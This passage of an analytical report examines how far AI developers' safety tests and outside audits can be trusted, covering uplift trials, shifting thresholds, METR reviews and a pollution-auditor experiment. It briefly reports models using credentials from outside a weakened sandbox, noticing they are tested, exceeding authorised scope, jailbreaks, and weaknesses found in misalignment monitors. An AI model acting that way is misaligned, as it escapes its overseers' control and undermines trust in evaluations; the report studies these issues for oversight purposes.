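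Regulators sometimes widened the standard tests. Three Nordic countries disagreed with other European countries about whether BPA harms the developing brain, and *Qualichem In Vivo* describes how the dispute led to a new study of that question. The US government went further with CLARITY-BPA, a joint programme that began in 2012. FDA scientists ran a large GLP study in rats, and academic laboratories examined animals or tissue from the same programme for effects that the standard tests leave out.

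When the main results appeared in 2018, the FDA took them as support for its view that current uses were safe. Several of the academic scientists pointed to harm at the lowest dose. Sharing the animals had removed many arguments about how the work was done, but the two sides still disagreed about which changes count as harm.

In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of changes in the immune cells of mice. The cut shows how much a safety judgement can change when a regulator considers outcomes that earlier standard studies had not covered. It doesn't prove that critics of those studies were right about every effect, and other European bodies disputed the new limit.

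### Randomised evidence in schools

Education is a milder case, because the US mostly preferred randomised trials to other evidence without requiring them. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, directed schools to spend federal money on methods backed by "scientifically based research". Another law that year created the Institute of Education Sciences. The Institute funds research and runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching programmes. At first, the Clearinghouse largely reserved its top rating for randomised trials.

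The policy addressed a weakness in comparing schools that adopt a new reading programme with schools that don't, which is that the adopters may already have keener teachers or richer parents. Randomised trials had been rare in education but became much more common.

Randomised trials suit some questions better than others. A researcher can randomly assign a packaged reading course to 40 schools and test the pupils at the end of the year. It is harder to randomly assign a new way of funding schools, or to learn from average test scores why a course worked in one town and failed in the next. A National Academies committee that reviewed the Institute of Education Sciences in 2022 urged it to pay more attention to how schools carry out programmes and whom those programmes help.

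The Institute also funded exploratory research and work on better measurements, so trials never replaced all other research. Nobody knows what researchers would have studied without the policy, so its effect on the range of research is harder to judge than the difference between two sides of a car.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

The dispute over BPA offers one of the most transferable lessons, which is to run a positive control. AI evaluators can do this by trying their test on a model they know has the dangerous ability or flaw in question. If the test misses it, a clean result on a new model means little. Evaluators can also choose test conditions at random, as IIHS does for roofs, and announce the main outcome in advance. All three methods work regardless of how long a product stays on the market.

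Medicine's long trials depend on the treatment staying the same. In Kaplan and Irvin's later group of heart trials, the median time from first funding to publication was eight years. That delay was acceptable because aspirin was still the same drug at the end. But new AI models overtook the ones being tested even during the eight-week Active Site trial.

AI systems also change after they are tested. A company that alters a drug usually has to satisfy the regulator again, and a car's frame can't be changed overnight. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards within a day, and earlier test results may no longer apply. Measuring the product in ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, would help with these changes and with models that can detect when they are being tested. But deception is harder to measure than exhaust gas, and a regulator needs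 to act before a catastrophe appears in the usage data.

When the risk is misuse, a narrow test is more dangerous for AI models than for cars, because attackers can choose a weakness the test didn't cover. If crashes are equally likely on either side of a car and the maker strengthens only one side, drivers and passengers are better protected in half of those crashes. If there are two ways to misuse a model and the developer blocks only the one it tested, well-informed attackers will use the other, and the total harm might hardly fall. Many attackers won't know which way is open, so the real effect will usually lie between these extremes.

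The other fields could also study a fairly stable population. Doctors can recruit people who have the disease, and next year's patients will probably resemble this year's. IIHS can use death records to decide which types of crash to test. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, and the people they test are still getting better at using the models.

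## How far can developers' tests of their own models be trusted?

AI developers run most of the safety evaluations of their own models, so the company that designs a test usually also stands to lose from a bad result. It chooses which risk to test, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, what to compare the model with, what result counts as dangerous, when to stop, and what to publish. A company can bias the result through any of these choices without falsifying anything, and often without noticing.

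Anthropic's system cards are the best place to see how developers make these choices. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift study. Much of the criticism below would be impossible without what Anthropic has published.

### From a threat to a test

Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, which in 2025 it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reaches the ASL-3 weapons threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon. It reaches the ASL-4 threshold if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic describes most of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations, meaning that a low score shows the model is below a threshold, but a high score does not show that it has reached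 one.

Developers first have to decide which weapons to test for. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency handled radiological and nuclear risks and shared only high-level results. Putting biology first is sensible, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift from Amazon's model in the radiological domain, which they would have missed if they had tested only biology.

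Developers also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. Anthropic usually runs uplift studies on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This is good practice, because refusals would hide what the model can do. But the studies take so long that Anthropic runs them on an earlier version and relies on automated tests to argue that the released model is similar.

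Elicitation can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. For one programming task in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic published both figures, but a company that had tried only its standard software would have honestly reported a result below the threshold.

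An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raises the same problem for a later model. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The reviewers estimate that people got two to ten times the model's resources. At the reviewers' own prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, the ratio is six to 15, excluding the cost of the model's computer time. They still agree with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model.

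### The comparison group

Anthropic compares people who have its model with people who have only the internet, because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. But its policy measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. The trial descriptions don't explain how Anthropic kept AI-written search results from the control group.

It is also unclear from the descriptions whether Anthropic assigned people to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which group had written each plan. Amazon's graders did not know this. Gupta and colleagues write that Anthropic's assessments had no control groups. They may have meant an earlier assessment, but the trials in the system cards did have control groups.

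### The 2.53-fold result

In the Claude Opus 4 trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 produced 1.70-fold uplift.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of fivefold or more would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, and fivefold uplift was impossible. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which probably means an average score of 80%. That score was possible, and would have been 3.2 times the control group's.

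The result of 2.53 is below 2.8, but the trial was too small to show whether the true figure was too. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points without explaining what the range represents. If 13 points is the standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is the standard error, the interval is much wider.

The grading also changed. In the card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported uplift of about 2.1-fold. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and the figure for the same model fell to 1.53-fold, but Anthropic kept the threshold at 2.8. If the new rubric lowered Claude Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, the old one would have put it at about 3.5, well over the threshold. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the rubrics.

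Anthropic acted cautiously. Its test result of 2.53 was below its own limit, so it could have released the model without extra safeguards. It judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 and added the safeguards, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures.

### Expert trials and a moving threshold

For the ASL-4 threshold, Anthropic ran a harder trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol. Deloitte's rubric included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 4.5 card that it pre-registered two warning signs: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The card's description does not link to a public registration.

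Claude Opus 4.5 produced 1.97-fold uplift and 5.8 critical failures. Claude Opus 4 had produced 1.82-fold uplift in an earlier round. Both were below the 2-fold threshold, but Opus 4.5 would have reached it if the control group had averaged 33.4%, half a percentage point less than the roughly 33.9% implied by the scores.

The card's text does not give the group sizes. Anthropic later disclosed, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that 10 people had the model and 11 did not. If their scores varied about as much as those in the Claude Opus 4 trial, the 95% interval for the 1.97 result runs from roughly 1.5 to 2.6. A reader who knew the group sizes would have given little weight to whether the result was above or below 2.

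The trial conditions also changed between rounds. Participants had two days in the Claude Opus 4 trial and four in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, and the control group did better with the extra time. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. This was the right choice, because comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with the earlier control group would have given a ratio of about 2.4, some of which would have come from the longer deadline.

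The Claude Opus 4.6 system card gives the average score with Claude Opus 4.5 as 0.61, but Anthropic had previously reported it as 0.668. The description of the trial doesn't explain the difference. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio between the two scores would fall from 1.97 to 1.8.

Anthropic also made its criterion for raising the alarm harder to meet, changing it from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. It attributes the change to further analysis and expert advice.

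| Model used by participants | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Alarm under the old line (4.5)? | Alarm under the new line (1.8)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 (first reported as 5.8) | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Yes | No |

The change made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose card included it, but it affected the next model in the table, which would have set off the old alarm.

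The new line is defensible because one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 180 would contain none of them at an average of 4.5 failures, and about one in seven at an average of 1.8. (Both shares would be higher if some participants were much better than others.) A model could therefore cross the old line while almost every protocol would still fail, but it crosses the new one only when a fair number might work, which seems late for a catastrophic risk. Keeping the old line might not have changed the release, because by then Anthropic was using this trial to assess help with known weapons, and Claude Mythos Preview already had safeguards against that.

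A pre-registered criterion can also be lenient from the start. In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists wrote reports on new biological workflows. Anthropic would have counted the result as an alarm only if the groups with and without the model differed significantly and some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as well, but the experts didn't broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed. Requiring statistical significance with only 20 people makes an alarm less likely, whatever the model can do.

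Developers also have room to interpret the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's newer "CB-2" threshold covers models that can significantly help well-resourced teams to create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" by making such teams more productive. It judged the model by what it had meant, which was help as great as a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert, and said that it would probably revise the policy to match. That reading is plausible, since even a word processor makes a team more productive. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that decides what the wording means after seeing the results.

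### When to stop, and what to publish

A developer can keep testing until it gets a clear answer, or stop when the evidence seems sufficient. Anthropic based its decision to release Claude Sonnet 4 on initial results from its uplift trial, which had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The company planned more analysis but did not expect the conclusion to change.

A developer can also switch to other evidence when the planned test stops giving a reassuring result. Anthropic used automated research tasks to judge whether a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher. On one set, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out the capability. Anthropic then gave weight to a survey of 18 staff, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. This was consistent with its stated rule that it would look more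 closely at a model scoring above the threshold, but it meant moving from a fixed measure to the opinions of its own employees.

For Claude Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests had become too easy, and the judgement rested mainly on a new survey. In its summary, Anthropic reports that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months. At first, though, eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic went back to the five who had not called it unlikely, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent, and all of them had either misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds.

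The follow-up may well have corrected mistakes. But Anthropic doesn't report going back to the 11 who had given the convenient answer, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Rechecking only the inconvenient answers could only shift the result in Anthropic's favour. The employees also knew who was asking. Anthropic published the original answers and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", so careful readers could judge for themselves, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the employees all agreed.

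### OpenAI's 2024 biology trial

OpenAI's best-known trial shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. The study, published in January 2024, tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, on written tasks about creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant.

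That conclusion depended on a correction for testing many outcomes at once. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only outcome tested. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate and that the study was more worrying than OpenAI suggested. With about 25 people per group, correcting for ten tests would cut the chance of detecting a moderate effect from about 40% to under 15%.

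OpenAI disclosed enough for Marcus to make his case, and it described the results as a possible early sign of uplift. The statistical correction it used is also standard in academic research. The trial now matters only for its method, because GPT-4 is far behind current models.

### What developers can do that outsiders usually can't

Developers have the unreleased model, including versions without safeguards, months before anyone else. They can run a test on several versions and keep the highest score, as Anthropic does for its automated weapons tests. They know which techniques get the best performance from their model, and they can fix a faulty test in an afternoon. Testing in-house also avoids the security risk of giving an unprotected model, or detailed weapons questions, to more people than necessary.

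Some evidence exists only inside the company. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be a response to the test itself. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. To compensate, it also used monitoring from training, records of internal use, studies of the model's inner workings and tests by outside bodies.

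These advantages are a good reason for developers to test their own models, but a weaker reason to rule out outside testing, since a company can choose to give outsiders access.

### Results that hurt the company

In 2026, several developers published or acted on findings that were bad for business. On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. Under the definition quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model at this level can develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a broad goal. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent level, so neither would have had to make this announcement if the model had been theirs.

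Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In June, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models.

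Shelving a finished model is the most convincing of these, because the developer loses revenue. A high danger rating has some promotional value because it advertises a powerful product, and OpenAI began to roll out Astra, with limits on its cyber abilities, two days after the announcement.

A developer's finding that its own model is dangerous deserves more trust than a finding that it is safe. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a developer flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 91% chance of being dangerous, and a cleared one has a 5% chance. If commercial pressure halves the share of dangerous models the developer flags, to 40%, a flagged model still has an 83% chance of being dangerous, but the chance for a cleared model rises to 13%. The public cases show that developers sometimes flag their own models, but they can't show how often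 developers fail to flag dangerous ones.

### Late, missing and thin reports

Outsiders can't judge a test that a company hasn't reported. In 2025, Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Similar delays could now violate California's SB 53, although a company can still argue about which models the law covers.

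The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies an average of about 40 out of 100 in its December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index covers training data, computing power and other topics as well as safety tests. Its criteria and list of companies changed between editions, so the fall in the average does not accurately measure the change in any one company's openness.

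The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of human uplift studies is more specific but older, and it depends on what companies publish. No public report appears to have counted such studies across the industry in late 2026.

Reports can also mislead by what they include. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers that report results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such results understate how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards. They also note that OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice laboratory benchmark as open-ended questions for its o3 report. The change probably made the test better, but it would have misled a reader who compared the score with published scores under the same benchmark name.

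### Industry-funded trials in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how sponsorship affects study results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%).

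Poor technique doesn't explain the gap, because sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random assignment and more often had adequate blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. These methods reduce bias in a comparison once researchers have chosen it, but they don't stop a sponsor from comparing its drug with a weak rival or a poor dose of a good one, picking a flattering outcome, leaving a disappointing study unpublished, or writing a conclusion more favourable than the data support. Heres and colleagues found in 2006 that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's own product, so rival drugs could each appear better than the other in trials paid for by their own makers.

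Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund the products most likely to work. The review's estimate is also least certain for harms, the outcome closest to AI safety. Sponsored studies were 37% more likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 36% less likely to nearly three times as likely.

AI developers may have worse incentives than drug companies in one respect. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, and a small sample or careless measurement usually makes that less likely. In an uplift study, the developer would prefer to find no effect, so carelessness works in its favour. Too few participants, too little time to learn the model, weak elicitation and AI use in the control group all make a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely, even if the developer doesn't cheat.

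### Would a mandate leave less to the developer?

A required trial, a shared test and public pre-registration would each limit different choices.

| Developer's choice | Required randomised trial | Shared test | Public pre-registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk to test | Limited for the risks the rule names | Limited for the risks the test covers | Visible in advance |
| Elicitation effort | Open | Limited if the test sets a procedure | Visible in advance |
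| Comparison group | Required, though it may be a poor one | Often replaced by experts' scores | Visible in advance |
| Danger threshold | Open unless the rule sets it | Limited if the test sets it | Fixed for one study |
| When to stop | Open unless the rule sets a sample size | Mostly fixed | Planned size fixed |
| What to publish | Open unless the rule covers it | Scores comparable if published | Missing results visible |

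Requiring randomised trials would help least with the problems in Anthropic's studies. Random assignment would have strengthened the studies, but most of the doubt about them comes from small groups, changes to the rubric and threshold, and missing details. A developer could meet the requirement with an equally small randomised trial.

A shared test would have prevented the change of rubric, or at least applied the change to every company at once. But developers would lose one of their strengths, because they could no longer adapt the test quickly to a new ability.

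Pre-registration deals with more of the choices and takes little effort, but it only works if outsiders can see the plan. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on proprietary tests, and cite a METR review in which only nine of 12 published safety policies contained capability thresholds. Anthropic's experience also shows that registering a threshold for one study doesn't prevent a company from changing it before the next. A simple addition would be to require developers to report each new result against both the old and new thresholds. Companies could lodge sensitive plans with a government institute and publish only the date and the number of outcomes.

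Mandatory trials would burden smaller firms most. Judging by the Active Site trial, a trial with 440 people per group might cost up to $11 million. That is about 2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin, and about 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A small developer might also have to hold back its only product during a trial, while a big one can carry on with its other work. Several small developers could share a trial of similar models, although the result would be less informative about each model.

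Shared tests are cheap to run, so they give large firms less of an advantage, provided that every firm can get them. Anthropic notes that major developers share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. A rule that required a private test would have to guarantee access for companies outside the Forum. Pre-registration requires little more from a small firm than the time to write the plan.

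Few companies run uplift studies, and cost doesn't explain why. Six developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison had none, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which could all easily have afforded a trial.

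## Do outside testers and auditors produce better evidence?

Outside testers have caught errors and overconfident claims in developers' safety reports, sometimes while agreeing with the reports' conclusions. But the developer usually sets the terms of their work, and they see only the material it agrees to show them. The most direct evidence that such terms matter comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported much more honestly under a system in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

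### Independence, access and competence

An independent test can still be poor if the testers lack access or competence. Independence means the developer can't reward or punish testers for what they find. Access covers what testers may see and do, such as running a model without its safeguards, reading training records or interviewing staff. Competence is the skill to design a sound test and interpret the result.

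Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Claude may be competent to review it, but it isn't independent, because it belongs to the family of models being assessed.

METR staff reviewed the same assessment from outside in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. The veto seems to have done no harm here, but the public might never hear of a review that Anthropic blocked.

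Government testers can sometimes work without a developer's permission. CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek but not neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which presented the results as a sign of American leadership in AI.

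Independent auditors can still lack relevant expertise. An accountant who audits a developer under Illinois's new law, for example, might not be able to tell a good biology test from a bad one.

Outside testers' level of access can matter a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model cleared under commercial pressure has a 13% chance of being dangerous. If outsiders run their own tests on the cleared models, catch half of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones, the chance that a model they pass is dangerous falls to 7%. If they see only the developers' reports and catch a tenth of the dangerous ones, it falls only to 12%, however independent they are.

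### Who tests from outside

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes a three-stage approach. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they find something worrying, staff spend one or two weeks on manual work, including some expert red-teaming. Serious concerns lead to several more weeks of testing, which can include a human uplift study.

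This saves effort, but a dangerous model that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 20% of dangerous models and the second misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss 28%. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. It also thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

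As an outside evaluator, METR tests models before release, reviews developers' risk reports, and tries to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free model use. It depends on donors instead, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

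Paid contractors have different incentives. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's uplift trials, but Anthropic set the thresholds for interpreting the grades. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

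Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may well do careful work, but publishing a damaging finding could put that joint business at risk as well as the testing contract.

### Checking Anthropic's conclusions

Two of METR's 2026 reviews can be compared directly with the developer's own judgement. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

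Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it was small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer without adequate support. METR objected to the quality of the analysis, which a careful colleague inside the company could also have criticised.

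METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original. Readers can therefore see what was wrong with the report before an outsider reviewed it.

The second disagreement was about how to describe an uncertain number. In its published August report, Anthropic claimed a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

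Anthropic's sentence accurately described its central estimate but made the estimate sound more reassuring than it was. Outsiders could discover this only by reading the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

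METR also spent 11 weeks making its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

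That estimate was still partly Anthropic's, because METR used the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR also drew on interviews and informal polls, in which staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. There is good reason to distrust such answers even when outside researchers collect them, because the software developers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

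The public can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up too.

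That is a reasonable concern, because METR was studying the danger of rapid progress. But it means readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR has less reason to mislead them, although readers still can't reproduce the result.

Outsiders have also found faults by attacking a system instead of reviewing a report. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic and also found several. These findings are easier to trust than a disputed estimate, because the company can reproduce a vulnerability and fix it.

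All these cases involve companies that agreed to give METR access and have the results published. Companies with more to hide may be less likely to agree, so the cases can't show how accurate developers' reports are in general.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required such factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a new system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

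The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors passed about 88% of the factories that broke the limit.

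Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was modest, but the experiment changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits or the penalties.

This is direct evidence that the terms of an audit can change its result. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the overall comparison can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the payment system might get a much smaller benefit.

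The work of Gujarat's auditors was also easier to check, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and the legal limit is a number. Two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Repeat checks could still establish some facts about an AI evaluation, such as whether a benchmark score is correct or whether a company left out an inconvenient test.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified testers to choose from. Gujarat had many auditing firms, but only a few organisations can investigate how a leading AI company trains its models. If the lottery included firms with no relevant experience alongside METR, it might make testers more independent but less competent.

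METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, refuse payment from developers for their current assessments. That removes one of the conflicts of interest in Gujarat's old system, but developers still choose their testers and can decline to invite them back. An auditor in Gujarat had a reason to please a factory even if the fee did not depend on the result, because the factory could hire someone else the next year.

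### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would also compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

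Auditors would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, and a safe model can become dangerous if stolen. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
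| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less on the company's word | A broader picture of risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | Company-wide risks, with greater confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

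Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors would need access to a model's inner workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff. Some auditors could read secret material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share even in this way. This would protect secrets, but the auditor would have to check that the summary was accurate and complete.

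METR's access in its assessment of Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, though the assessment concentrated on one risk. Even with that access, METR could not have ruled out that Anthropic had hidden something important. A claim at AAL-4 would require methods that don't yet exist, so a company that advertised an audit as proof of honesty would be overstating what auditors can do.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose measures themselves instead of checking the ones a company prefers. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would expire when those assumptions no longer held. That would suit products that change weekly better than a one-year certificate.

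To protect independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and for a body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

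The proposal's many contributors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the claim that audits would improve safety decisions still needs testing. An experiment like Gujarat's, with evaluators assigned at random and some of their work repeated, would be a good way to test it.

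### Permission, time and mistakes

Developers can end most outside testing by withdrawing permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any participating company could have pulled out partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

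Outside testers also have little time before a release. Several weeks may be enough for thorough red-teaming, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

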